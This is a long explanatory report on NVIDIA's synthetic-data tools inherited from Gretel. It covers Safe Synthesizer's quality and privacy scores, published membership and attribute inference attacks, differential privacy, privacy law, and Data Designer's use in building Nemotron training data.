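This weighting can hide a serious failure. Suppose a table has seven columns of numbers and categories, which score 9, and one column of doctors' notes, which comes out as gibberish and scores 0. The SQS would be (7 × 9 + 1 × 0) ÷ 8, or about 7.9, which NVIDIA rates "Very Good" and considers usable for most analysis and machine learning. Anyone who needs the notes can find the problem in the report's separate scores.

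NVIDIA's labels are also more favorable than Gretel's were. Gretel called the middle of its five grades "Moderate", while NVIDIA calls its middle grade, for scores from 4.0 to 5.9, "Good". Yet NVIDIA mentions "noticeable utility gaps" in its guidance for that range and advises using the data only for exploratory analysis.

Resemblance is only one aspect of quality. GovTech Singapore's *Quality Evaluation of Synthetic Data* distinguishes it from usefulness, which one can test by training a model on each table and comparing the results, and from coherence, which is whether the rows obey the rules of their field. The SQS doesn't test either of these directly. A high score justifies running those tests, and a hospital planning to train a cancer model should run them before relying on the data.

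Rare cases could disappear from the data with almost no effect on the score. If five of 1,000 patients have a rare form of a disease and the synthetic table contains none, the Jensen-Shannon distance for that column is only about 0.05, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The tool then averages this with the distances for all the other columns, so the loss has even less effect on the final score.

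### Hardware and limits

Safe Synthesizer runs only on Linux machines with an NVIDIA graphics processor. NVIDIA recommends an A100, a data-centre chip, with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, and says a typical job takes between 15 minutes and two hours. Many hospitals would have to rent suitable hardware, which may mean sending the original records off-site.

Any method that learns from examples has trouble with small tables. Safe Synthesizer stops with an error if a table has fewer than 200 records, because it cannot set aside enough of them for its tests, according to NVIDIA's *Evaluating Data*. NVIDIA's *Data Synthesis* recommends at least 1,000 records, or 10,000 with differential privacy switched on. Gretel used to recommend more, with a minimum of 3,000 training examples and preferably 5,000 or even 50,000.

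Generating a larger table does not make up for a small original. NVIDIA advertises "unlimited records", but it also explains in *About Generating Safe Synthetic Data* that the tool "interpolates from existing data". *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Libraries for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) found that older generators did significantly better when they produced as many rows as they were trained on than when they produced ten times as many. An LLM might do somewhat better than these generators because of its pre-training.

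Records linked over time are even harder to synthesize. If Maria visits the hospital 12 times, her visits take up 12 rows, and a model that learns each row separately may put a follow-up appointment before the diagnosis. Users can group the rows by patient so that the model learns each history as one example. Each full history must then fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

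NVIDIA's published figures for this limit come from a packaged version of the tool that it retired in October 2026. By default, that version could handle roughly 50 columns, or sequences of about 20 rows, but NVIDIA recommended staying below 30 columns and ten rows. Users could enlarge the window up to sixfold, which made the run longer. If even one patient's history was too long, training would not start. The limits may be looser with the current default model, but NVIDIA still labels its support for event sequences and time series "experimental".

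## How well does synthetic data protect the people in the original records?

Two months before the sale, Gretel researchers Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* that people often assume synthetic data is private because its rows do not correspond to real ones, and that this assumption "is not always valid". NVIDIA is less cautious, promising "no one-to-one mapping" between synthetic and real records and claiming that generating synthetic data is often enough protection by itself.

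In a well-known sample of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, exactly one has "Holland-Netherlands" as a native country. For *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a GAN on part of the data, sometimes with this person's record and sometimes without it. "Holland-Netherlands" appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when the record was included and in none when it was left out. The synthetic rows with that value were not copies of the real record, or even the rows most similar to it. Still, anyone who knew of the one Dutch-born person could tell from seeing that value in the synthetic data that the model had trained on that person's record.

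If the original table lists breast cancer patients, as in an example from Steier and colleagues, anyone who learns that a person is in it also learns the diagnosis. Being in a census sample is much less sensitive.

### How the attacks work

A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, describe a version in which the attacker sees only the published synthetic table. The attacker also knows which software made it, has the target's record, and has some similar records from elsewhere, such as an earlier year's hospital data. To find out whether Maria Keller, the invented patient from the previous section, was in the hospital's table, the attacker would proceed as follows:

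1. Draw many sample tables from the similar records, train a generator on each, and produce synthetic tables from it. These practice generators are called shadow models.
2. Add Maria's record to each sample table and do the same again.
3. Train a classifier to tell the synthetic tables made with Maria from those made without her, using features such as averages, counts and correlations.
4. Run the classifier on the table that the hospital published.

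Stadler and colleagues measure success by the attacker's advantage, which is the chance that the attacker says Maria was in the data when she was, minus the chance that the attacker says so when she wasn't. The advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

In an attribute inference attack, an attacker uses known facts about a person to infer a missing one. For example, an attacker who knows Maria's age, city and medication might want her diagnosis. The attacker finds the synthetic rows that match those facts most closely and picks the most common diagnosis among them.

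A correct guess does not always mean that the table leaked anything about Maria. The attacker could guess that Maria has atrial fibrillation just from knowing she takes apixaban, even if she had never visited this hospital. Medical data has to preserve such links between drugs and conditions to be useful. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) therefore counts as a privacy violation only what the attacker learns because the person's own record was in the training data. Testing for this requires running the attack both with and without that record in the training data.

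### What the attacks have found

Stadler and colleagues ran the first of these attacks on synthetic versions of the census sample and of hospital records from Texas, with 1,000 people in each training table. They chose five targets at random and five who stood out, such as patients with exceptionally large bills or unusually severe illness. The synthetic data protected the randomly chosen people almost perfectly. Against four of the five unusual Texas patients, one form of the attack had an average advantage of more than 0.2 with all three generators tested. For one patient, the average advantage exceeded 0.995 when the generator was a GAN, so publishing synthetic data protected this person no better than publishing the original.

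Most companies do not run attacks like this, because training hundreds of shadow models takes a lot of computing power. Many instead measure the distance from each synthetic row to the closest real record, and do the same for real records that the generator never saw. The synthetic table passes if it is no closer to the training data than the unseen records are. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that half of the leading vendors rely entirely on such tests.

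Yao and colleagues checked the distance tests against real attacks on more than 10,000 synthetic tables, from nine combinations of generator and dataset. In seven combinations, every table passed the distance tests. For one of these seven, they ran the attack against all 1,000 people in the training data and measured its AUC for each person. The AUC is the probability that the attack gives a higher suspicion score to a table made with that person's record than to one made without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54. In a combination where some tables failed the distance tests, the attack worked just as well on the tables that passed.

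These attackers could train 1,000 shadow models for each target and had plenty of similar data, advantages few real attackers would have. But a less demanding attack on TabDDPM, the diffusion model that outperformed an LLM in the previous section's quality comparison, also succeeded against tables that had passed. On most of them, it identified more than 5% of the people in the training data without wrongly naming anyone else.

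### Tables and text from LLMs

LLMs have an additional weakness because they write numbers a few digits at a time. A model can reproduce a long run of digits from one person's record in a row that otherwise looks different, and ordinary distance measures may fail to detect it. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that counts how many single-character changes would turn a real record into the nearest synthetic row. A low count suggests that the record was in the model's training data. The attacker needs only the synthetic table and the record being tested.

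Their results below are averaged across the five public datasets used to train the models. Both scores are AUCs, so 0.5 means no better than chance. The second score measures how well a prediction model trained on the synthetic data works on real data.

| Generator | Success of the attack | Usefulness of the data |
|---|---|---|
| RealTabFormer (LLM) | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters (LLM) | 0.56 | 0.88 |
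| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters (LLM) | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| GReaT (LLM) | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters (LLM) | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| CTGAN (GAN) | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| DP-2Stage (LLM with differential privacy) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For most of the fine-tuned LLMs, the average leak was small. Mistral's low figure is the most relevant to Safe Synthesizer, which can also use Mistral, but it is not very reassuring because the data Mistral produced was poor. The model may have leaked little only because it hadn't learned much from the training records. Ward and colleagues suspect that the newer models needed different training settings. RealTabFormer made the most useful data and leaked the most, even though its designers had included a check to stop it from producing rows too close to real ones. On its worst dataset, the attack correctly identified 35% of the training records while wrongly flagging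 10% of the others.

The attack worked better when the training rows contained more digits and when the model generated more rows. Producing ten times as many rows as the original table raised the AUC by as much as 0.2. Safe Synthesizer's default settings leave medical record and bank account numbers in the training data. A hospital can reduce both risks by replacing those numbers before training and publishing no more rows than it needs. Ward and colleagues also stopped their attack, with little loss of quality, by making the model choose less likely digits slightly more often.

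Fine-tuning was safer than the main alternative, which is to put some real rows in a large model's prompt and ask it to generate more. When Llama 3.3 70B was used this way, the attack had an average AUC of 0.63, and 0.97 in the 20 worst of 315 runs.

*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test for free text, such as doctors' notes. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral on film reviews and on news articles using LoRA, the method that Safe Synthesizer uses. They planted test passages, called canaries, 12 times each in the training data, then tried to work out which canaries the model had been trained on. When the canaries were ordinary passages, an attacker who saw only the synthetic text reached an AUC of 0.74 for reviews and 0.68 for news. An attacker who could query the model and see the probability it gave each word reached 0.91 and 0.99.

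Private notes rarely appear 12 times, so a typical patient faces less risk than these results suggest. Meeus and colleagues estimated that a passage had to occur 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model itself. The synthetic text almost never repeated long phrases from the canaries, and the attack worked mainly by detecting small changes in how often pairs of words occurred together. Very unusual passages were the easiest to detect in the model but hard to detect in its output, because the model was unlikely to generate anything like them. A hospital that publishes only synthetic notes therefore takes a much smaller risk than one that also shares the fine-tuned model.

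### What differential privacy guarantees

An attack that fails may only have been a weak attack. Differential privacy takes the opposite approach and sets a limit on what any attack can learn, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let M be the training program, and let D and D′ be two tables that differ by one record, such as the hospital's table with and without Maria. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of tables and every set S of possible results:

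P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means no result can be much more likely with Maria's record than without it. The privacy budget ε limits how much more likely a result can be, and δ allows a small probability of exceeding that limit. Lower values of both give more privacy.

Leaving δ aside, the formula means that a result can multiply an attacker's odds that Maria was in the data by at most e^ε. If the attacker initially thinks the probability is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the odds could rise to 2,981 to 99, a probability of about 97%.

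| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest level a 1% suspicion could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 times | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 97% |
| 12 | 162,755 times | 99.9% |

Safe Synthesizer leaves differential privacy off by default. When users turn it on, ε defaults to 8, and NVIDIA's *Differential Privacy* recommends starting between 8 and 12 and reducing it as needed. At those settings, an attacker could in principle go from a faint suspicion to near certainty without breaking the mathematical guarantee. That guarantee is therefore weaker than NVIDIA's claim that "individual records cannot be identified".

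The tool sets δ to 1/n^1.2, where n is the number of training records. For 10,000 records, δ is about 0.000016, and it applies to each person separately. A program that published each record in full with that probability would satisfy the definition but have about a 15% chance of exposing at least one person. Safe Synthesizer's method does not fail in this way, but the example shows why a smaller δ is better. NVIDIA's *NeMo Safe Synthesizer Tutorial* recommends 1/n², which is 0.00000001 for 10,000 records.

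By default, the guarantee also covers only single rows. If Maria has 12 visits in 12 rows, an ε of 8 per row allows an ε of 96 for her whole history, which is too high to be a meaningful limit. Users can fix this by grouping the rows by patient, so that the guarantee covers all of a patient's rows together.

### How the training works

Safe Synthesizer implements differential privacy with an algorithm called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In normal training, the program calculates a gradient, a long list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to the model that would reduce its error. DP-SGD changes the procedure in four steps:

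1. It calculates a separate gradient for each record in a small batch, instead of one for the whole batch.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length, which is 1 by default. If Maria's unusual record produces a gradient of length 5, the program divides it by five, so her record can't pull the model further than anyone else's.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise drawn from a bell curve. The noise is large enough to obscure the contribution of any one record.
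4. It keeps a running total of the privacy lost over all the training steps, so that the total stays within the chosen ε and δ.

With B records in a batch, gradients g₁ to g_B and a maximum length C, the change to the model follows:

average gradient = [clip(g₁, C) + … + clip(g_B, C) + noise] ÷ B

Dividing by the batch size, B, explains why NVIDIA recommends large batches. The amount of noise needed to hide one record is the same however many records are in the batch, so the noise affects the average less as the batch grows. NVIDIA's tutorial raises the batch size from 1 to 16.

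After training, the hospital can generate as many rows as it likes without using more of the privacy budget, because the guarantee applies to the model and therefore to everything it produces. This removes the problem Ward and colleagues found with large synthetic tables, at least within the limit ε sets.

### How likely is the worst case?

Real attacks usually fall far short of the theoretical limit, which supports those who defend a high ε. When Stadler and colleagues used a differentially private generator with ε = 10, the attacker's advantage against one unusual Texas patient was 0.23, compared with a guaranteed limit of almost 1. At ε = 1, the advantage was 0.03 and the limit was 0.46. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, researchers who want to get close to the limit often have to give the attacker full access to the model and train it on only two or three records besides a very distinctive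 target, a setup no hospital would use.

An ε of 8 is much better than no differential privacy, even though the guarantee sounds weak, because clipping and noise make it harder for the model to memorise anyone. But how well this protects people in practice depends on attackers having no better attacks than the ones researchers have tried. Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines explain in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics* that differential privacy shows the risk is "at most this", while a successful attack shows it is "at least this". At ε = 8, there is a wide gap between these two bounds.

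The guarantee also fails if the software has a flaw. Stadler and colleagues tested two published generators at ε = 0.1, a very strict setting that should have kept the attacker's advantage below about 0.11. For two of five unusual patients, the advantage was above 0.9. Both programs had read the range of each column from the private data without adding noise, so an extreme value in one person's record showed up in the output. After the researchers fixed this, the advantage fell within the limit for most of the patients.

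### The cost in data quality

The noise that protects individuals also obscures some of the patterns that make the data useful. Stadler and colleagues trained models on different versions of the same Texas patient records to predict which of five mortality risk levels a patient belonged to.

| Training data | Accuracy with 1,000 records | Accuracy with 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
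| Synthetic, without differential privacy | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, with ε = 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

Differential privacy lowered accuracy by six percentage points with 1,000 records but by only half a point with 5,000, since each person affects the results less in a larger table. This supports NVIDIA's advice to have at least 10,000 records before turning on differential privacy. On the smaller table, traditional anonymisation, which removes rare values and makes others less precise, was more accurate than either kind of synthetic data, at 70.5%, but it left some of the unusual patients badly exposed.

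DP-2Stage was the only differentially private LLM that Ward and colleagues tested. At ε = 10, their attack on it failed, but prediction models trained on its data did no better than chance. DP-2Stage uses GPT-2, an old model, so NVIDIA's tool may well do better. Differential privacy also makes training take two to four times as long.

Strong privacy protection reduces the accuracy of synthetic data most for rare groups. If only five patients have a certain form of cancer, a model that is allowed to learn very little from any one of them will have trouble learning what they have in common. Attackers can also pick these patients out most easily, so the hospital can't give them strong protection and also expect the synthetic data to describe their illness accurately.

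### What does the Data Privacy Score measure?

Safe Synthesizer's Data Privacy Score, out of 10, is the average of its scores for resistance to membership inference and resistance to attribute inference. NVIDIA describes a score of 8 or more as "ready for external sharing", with very low remaining risk, but the evidence behind the score is not strong enough to support that advice.

For the membership score, the tool combines the 5% of records it set aside before training with an equal number of training records. It guesses that a record was in the training data if the nearest synthetic row is closer than a threshold. On the scale Steier and colleagues describe, the synthetic data gets the top grade if an attack's guesses are right less than half the time, and the lowest if they are right at least 80% of the time. NVIDIA averages the results of 360 simulated attacks, which use different records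 and thresholds.

This is better than a simple distance test because it measures whether an attacker could use the distances. But the attack is basic. It trains no shadow models and measures only how close whole rows are, so it could easily miss a single revealing value like "Holland-Netherlands" or a copied string of digits. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) also criticises distance measures for averaging over everyone, when privacy requires a limit on the harm to each person.

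The averaging is a serious problem for people like Maria. In a table of 5,000 patients, the tool sets aside 250. According to the code in NVIDIA's *membership_inference_protection*, it repeats the test ten times, so it uses at most 2,500 of the remaining 4,750 patients. The tool might never test Maria's record, and even if it did, one successful guess about her would barely change the average.

The attribute score has a different flaw. The tool uses some columns of a real record to find similar synthetic rows, then uses those rows to predict the other columns. NVIDIA's *attribute_inference_protection* code runs this test with only the training data and the synthetic data, not the records set aside earlier. The score therefore doesn't show whether a correct guess came from a leak or from a general pattern, such as the link between apixaban and atrial fibrillation. A very accurate synthetic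 table could get a low score without exposing anyone.

Averaging the two scores can hide the lower one. A table that scored 6 for membership and 10 for attributes would average 8, which NVIDIA calls "Excellent". As with the quality score, the label "Good" is generous, since NVIDIA itself warns of "meaningful privacy risk" in that range. The report also counts how often personal details from the original table reappear in the synthetic one, but this count does not affect the score.

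A low membership score is a good reason not to publish a table, because it means even a simple attack worked, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the table is safe. Haney and colleagues tried privacy measures from several open-source packages, though they do not name NVIDIA's. They found a successful attack on every combination of dataset and generator they tested, and the standard measures had very often rated the same generator "safe". They also found that testing only with records set aside from the original data, as NVIDIA's test does, limits which attacks one can simulate. For a sensitive table, the hospital should hire someone to attack it properly, focusing on its most unusual patients.

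The evaluation report can reveal information about the real records because the tool calculates it from them. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe an attack that reconstructs training records by repeatedly generating data and reading the privacy scores. The attack requires much more access than a published table provides, but the hospital doesn't need to publish the report with the data.

### How does privacy law treat synthetic data?

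Using Safe Synthesizer does not make a dataset legally anonymous, although NVIDIA calls the product "purpose-built for privacy compliance". Under the GDPR and its British equivalent, personal data is any information about an identifiable living person. Anonymous information falls outside these laws, so a hospital could share it much more freely. Training a generator on patient records still counts as processing personal data, even if the synthetic records it produces are anonymous.

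Neither law treats synthetic data as a special category. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, regulators have started to consider it as a way to protect privacy but have not issued specific rules. They apply the general test for anonymity instead. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) requires the risk of identifying someone to be "sufficiently remote", considering the methods that people are reasonably likely to use. The ICO asks whether a competent and motivated intruder with suitable resources could succeed. European and British guidance names three dangers to check:

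- **Singling out** means isolating one person in the data, as the value "Holland-Netherlands" did.
- **Linkability** means connecting records or datasets in a way that identifies someone.
- **Inference** means working out a fact about a person from other facts.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre argued that synthetic data makes identifying people "virtually impossible" because the original records are no longer there. Ganev and De Cristofaro disagree, citing attacks like those described above. They conclude that synthetic data without further protection should not count as anonymous, that distance tests are unlikely to meet the legal standard, and that differential privacy could meet it in suitable circumstances. Their opinion as computer scientists does not bind any regulator, but it fits the experimental evidence much better than the Joint Research Centre's claim.

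The law sets no maximum ε and no passing score for a simulated attack. How much protection is enough depends on how sensitive the records are, who will receive the synthetic data, what else those people know, and whether they get only a table or can use the model that generated it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has advised that assessments of AI models should consider direct access to the model and use the latest attacks. A hospital would therefore find it easier to justify giving one synthetic table to a research partner under contract than letting the public query its model.

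Under European guidance, organisations should also reassess the risk regularly as technology improves. But a new assessment may come too late for a published table, because the hospital cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

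## What has NVIDIA done with Gretel's tools and team?

NVIDIA has dropped the Gretel name and turned the company's technology into two free tools, NeMo Safe Synthesizer and NeMo Data Designer. Data Designer generates new datasets from a specification, and NVIDIA's researchers use it to make training data for Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of openly released AI models and datasets. Most of the effort since the purchase seems to have gone into Data Designer.

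### From Gretel to NeMo

The Gretel brand lasted only a few months after the purchase. On 10 June 2025, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) announced a dataset made with "Gretel Data Designer (now part of NVIDIA, and soon integrated into NeMo)". NeMo is NVIDIA's collection of software for building and customising AI models. By August, the company was calling the tool NeMo Data Designer. *Gretel*, an entry in a directory run by the French trade body Numeum, now links to an NVIDIA page on synthetic data instead of one of Gretel's own.

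Gretel's customers got little public guidance. In their April 2025 post, Golshan and colleagues promised a single set of tools for generating data, running the computation and customising models, but still described Navigator as a current product. No known public notice gives a closing date for Gretel's cloud service or explains how customers should move their work, though NVIDIA may have told them privately.

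NVIDIA first offered Data Designer as packaged software that companies could run themselves. NVIDIA's catalogue page *NeMo Data Designer* dates this package to 6 August 2025 and labels it "early access", with limited support, while NVIDIA's *Release Notes for NeMo Microservices* call it a beta. The open-source version followed that autumn. According to Ecosyste.ms' *NeMo Data Designer*, its GitHub repository dates from 16 October 2025 and has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Version 0.6.1 came out on 1 June 2026, according to Gitpedia, and the newest version listed in NVIDIA's *Nemotron Super Text to SQL* is 1.0.1.

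NVIDIA has developed Safe Synthesizer more slowly. The tool was in early access by October 2025, and *Release 25.12.0* added a graphical interface in December. NVIDIA last updated the packaged version on 18 December 2025. Companies needed an NVIDIA AI Enterprise licence to use that version in production. NVIDIA moved all new development to a successor called NeMo Platform, and on 1 October 2026 it retired the family of packages that included both tools.

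By then the Safe Synthesizer team had also published its code under the Apache licence. The tool is the successor to Gretel's original business, but its open-source version had reached only 0.1.2 by mid-2026, and NVIDIA still describes it as early access in its NeMo Platform documentation. Version numbers are a rough guide, but NVIDIA evidently does not consider the tool finished.

### Where the founders went

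Watson and Golshan both work at NVIDIA, although synthetic data is now only part of their jobs. NVIDIA describes Watson as a senior director of product who helps lead work on synthetic data and on OpenShell, software for running AI agents more safely. It describes Golshan as a senior director of AI software who also leads product work on OpenShell. Golshan's recent NVIDIA posts are about controlling and monitoring agents. Both men worked in security before they founded Gretel, so they have partly returned to their old field.

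Myers may still have been involved around the beginning of 2026. Release notes collected in Safety's *Data-designer* list a small change to version 0.4.0 of Data Designer from an account called "johntmyers", which may be his. There is no sign that Laszlo Bock, the board member whom Greylock counts as a fourth founder, joined NVIDIA.

At least some of the research team stayed together. Amy Steier, the first author of Gretel's paper on privacy metrics, is also the first author of an NVIDIA dataset announcement from October 2025. One of Data Designer's most frequent contributors still uses the GitHub name "andreatgretel". NVIDIA has not said how many of Gretel's roughly 80 employees remain.

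### How Data Designer works

NVIDIA's *NeMo Data Designer Library* gives repetitive LLM output as one reason for the tool. If a developer asks an LLM for a product review 10,000 times, the reviews will tend to cover the same kinds of product in the same tone. Another reason is that an LLM answering separate requests cannot keep the relationships between fields realistic across the whole dataset.

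Data Designer therefore takes many of the decisions about variety away from the LLM. With Gretel's Navigator, a user could describe a table in a sentence and leave the rest to the models. In Data Designer, the user defines each column and chooses how to fill it:

- **Sampler columns** draw values at random from a list or a statistical distribution.
- **Seed columns** come from an existing dataset, such as a company's documents or passages from the web.
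- **LLM columns** contain text, code or structured records that a model writes in response to a prompt.
- **Expression columns** combine or calculate values from other columns.
- **Validation columns** record whether a value passes an automatic check, such as whether a database query has valid syntax.
- **Judge columns** contain scores from an LLM that grades the row against written criteria.

A prompt can include the names of other columns, and the software inserts that row's values before sending the prompt to the model. These references also set the order of generation. If the review prompt mentions the product's name and the name prompt mentions the category, Data Designer must fill in the category first, then the name, then the review. Columns that do not depend on each other can be generated at the same time. According to NVIDIA's *Dev Notes*, a series of posts by the tool's developers,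 this made generation 1.3 times faster on average.

Users normally generate a preview of about ten rows, correct the prompts, and only then pay for a full run.

### An example with product reviews

NVIDIA's *NeMo Data Designer*, the page for a free trial, uses product reviews as its example. A simpler version might have four categories (electronics, clothing, kitchenware and books), ratings from one to five stars, and three writing styles (brief, detailed and rambling). That makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. Data Designer would make one row as follows:

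1. The samplers draw a category, a rating and a style, for example kitchenware, two stars and rambling.
2. An LLM invents a kitchen product.
3. The LLM writes a rambling two-star review of that product.
4. A second LLM judges whether the review fits the product, rating and style. The user discards the row if the score is too low.

Suppose the user needs 10,000 good reviews and 80% of drafts pass. The number of drafts needed is the number of accepted rows divided by the pass rate:

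10,000 ÷ 0.80 = 12,500

This is an average, so a run of 12,500 would fall slightly short about half the time. Generating 12,650 would almost always be enough.

If all 60 combinations are equally likely, each gets about 208 of the 12,500 drafts, though random variation would put most counts between 180 and 237. The LLM might be biased toward cheerful five-star reviews, but it doesn't determine the rating. The user can also make some values more common. With weights of 2 for brief, 2 for detailed and 1 for rambling, a fifth of the drafts would be rambling.

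Filtering can undo some of this control. Each rating starts with 2,500 drafts. If the LLM is bad at writing one-star reviews, perhaps 60% of those pass, compared with 85% of the others. The overall pass rate is still 80%, but the final dataset has 1,500 one-star reviews and 2,125 of every other rating. The user needs to check the proportions after filtering and may have to generate more of the reviews that the judge rejects most often.

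The samplers need checking too. NVIDIA's example draws the star rating as a decimal number between 1 and 5 and converts it to a whole number. Rounding to the nearest whole number would make one-star and five-star reviews half as common as each of the other ratings, while dropping the decimals would practically never produce a five. Drawing from a list of the five ratings avoids both problems.

Sixty combinations also leave much of the variety to the LLM, because each one ends up with about 167 accepted reviews that could still resemble one another. NVIDIA's version adds product subcategories, an age range for the target customer, and an invented reviewer with a name, age and home city. It makes the subcategory depend on the category, so a book cannot end up under "cookware".

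### How reliable is the judge?

NVIDIA's *How to Build License-Compliant Synthetic Data Pipelines for AI Model Distillation* demonstrates a judge with an example that generates products, customers' questions and answers to those questions. A sampler randomly marks about half the rows. In those rows, the LLM has to answer without seeing the product details and is told to make up whatever it needs.

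In one such row, the LLM's answer listed merino wool and recycled nylon as materials in a cashmere-blend sweater. The judge, which was given the product details, correctly flagged both materials as invented. But it rated the answer "partially accurate", so a filter that removed only "inaccurate" answers would have kept it.

To keep the example simple, NVIDIA used the same model to write and judge the answers. Using a different model as the judge is safer, because a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Planting errors and counting how many the judge misses is a good way to test it before relying on it.

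### Does NVIDIA use it heavily for Nemotron?

Watson has called Data Designer Gretel's core product and said that NVIDIA uses it heavily to make data for pre-training and post-training (fine-tuning and the other stages after pre-training) Nemotron models. A developer of the tool gave a broad list of these uses in slides for a June 2026 talk at CCAPP, an astrophysics research centre at Ohio State University. All the results in the table are NVIDIA's own.

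| Purpose of the data | Amount | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 7,000 records (87 million tokens) | From 0% to 31.28% on BrowseComp |
| Using tools over several turns of conversation | 2 million records | From 2.5% to 27% accuracy |
| Producing output in a required format | 70 million tokens | From 80.2% to 86.5% on JSONSchemaBench |
| Writing SQL database queries | 96,500 records | From 26.77% to 41.80% on BIRD |
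| Scientific reasoning across fields (InfiniByte) | 14.9 billion tokens | 10% improvement on SciCode, tested on a Qwen 2.5 model |
| Science, technology and maths | 140 billion tokens | Gains of 3 to 5 points on four kinds of test |

NVIDIA does not explain in the slides how it made most of these comparisons, so the rise from 0% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, is hard to interpret. A model may score zero because it cannot operate the search tool, and a few thousand examples could fix that without making it much better at research.

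The technical reports support Watson's claim about post-training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) credits Data Designer with the 96,500 SQL records, and NVIDIA mentions the tool on that model's page in Microsoft's catalogue. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which Watson co-wrote, describes other uses in the Nemotron programme, including search and document understanding. NVIDIA included visual questions about long documents in the final training mix for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which handles images as well as text. The developers made 11.4 million question-and-answer pairs during that project. They later described a collection of text in 22 Indian languages (September 2026) and work on reading charts (October 2026).

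In pre-training, "heavily" describes the number of projects better than the volume of text. According to the slides, the 140 billion tokens of science and maths data made up about 2% of the pre-training data for Nemotron 3 Super. InfiniByte added about a tenth as much text. By comparison, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists 2.5 trillion tokens in one new collection of English web text, some of which NVIDIA rephrased or translated with AI.

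Data Designer has processed more than 2.5 trillion tokens in total, according to the same slides. That total presumably includes the prompts, the rejected drafts and everything given to the judges, so it isn't a measure of how much training data the tool has produced.

### The SQL dataset

NVIDIA used Data Designer to build a dataset for training Nemotron to turn ordinary requests into working SQL queries. *Engineering an Enterprise-Grade Text-to-SQL Dataset with NeMo Data Designer* explains that existing training sets mostly contain tidy databases with obvious column names. A real company's database might store prices as text with a dollar sign, or have both a "sales_orders" table and a "sales_orders_archive" table.

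The samplers first choose one of 60 industries, one of about 700 topics within them, a level of difficulty, an SQL technique and a type of messy data. They also choose the style of the request from five kinds of instruction, five kinds of language and four levels of politeness, or 100 combinations. Three LLM steps follow:

1. The LLM writes a request in plain language, such as a manager's question about quarterly sales.
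2. It writes a small database with three to five relevant tables, one or two irrelevant ones as distractions, and errors that the query will have to clean up.
3. It writes the SQL query that answers the request, using only the tables in that database.

Nathawani and colleagues split the work this way because an LLM that wrote everything at once often referred to tables that did not exist. They ran the process separately for three versions of SQL, since a query that works in one may fail in another.

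The team generated 300,000 records and kept 96,500. To be kept, a record had to pass a syntax check and get at least 3 out of 4 on each of 15 scores from five LLM judges. The judges scored the request, the query, the database, the cleaning of messy data and the use of background knowledge.

Sixteen checks can together reject 68% of drafts even if each one rejects only a few. If a draft had a 93% chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, it would pass all 16 only 31% of the time. At the team's actual pass rate of 32%, 10,000 accepted rows would take about 31,000 drafts, compared with 12,500 in the product review example.

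The main weakness is that nobody ran the queries to see whether they gave the right answers. The syntax check only establishes that a query is valid SQL, so an LLM judge is the only protection against errors such as adding up the wrong column. Nathawani and colleagues list running the queries as a next step.

Adding the dataset to fine-tuning still raised Nemotron 3 Super's score on BIRD by 15 points to 41.80%, averaged over five runs. BIRD tests whether a model's queries return the correct results on 1,534 questions about fairly messy databases. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 38.25%. NVIDIA ran this test itself, but a 15-point gain is too large to be due to chance. Nemotron started from a low score, though, and even after the gain it was far behind the best open models, which Nathawani and colleagues put at roughly 70%.

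### Science questions for pre-training

Data Designer can also start from real text. Corneil and Tramel used it to make Reasoning Question-Answer (RQA), a dataset for pre-training Nemotron 3 Nano. *Graduate-Level Science Reasoning Data with NeMo Data Designer* describes how they began with about 14 million web documents that had already been labelled as advanced and technically correct. Medicine was over-represented, so they selected documents in rotation from eight broad fields, and then from narrower subjects within each field.

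Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, read a passage from each document and wrote a graduate-level question inspired by it. The same model then tried to answer the question without seeing the passage. Corneil and Tramel kept its full reasoning, including false starts, because they wanted Nemotron to learn how to work through a problem. The final example did not include the passage.

They tested the data on an earlier model with eight billion parameters. All three versions in the table received 18,000 more training steps, but in two of them RQA replaced some of the ordinary web text. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, the next two tests cover maths, and the last two cover programming.

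| Share of RQA in the training mix | MMLU-Pro | Math 500 | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 42.7 | 53.3 |
| 4% | 44.3 | 73.4 | 82.8 | 47.2 | 54.8 |
| 8% | 45.8 | 73.4 | 84.8 | 45.6 | 53.8 |

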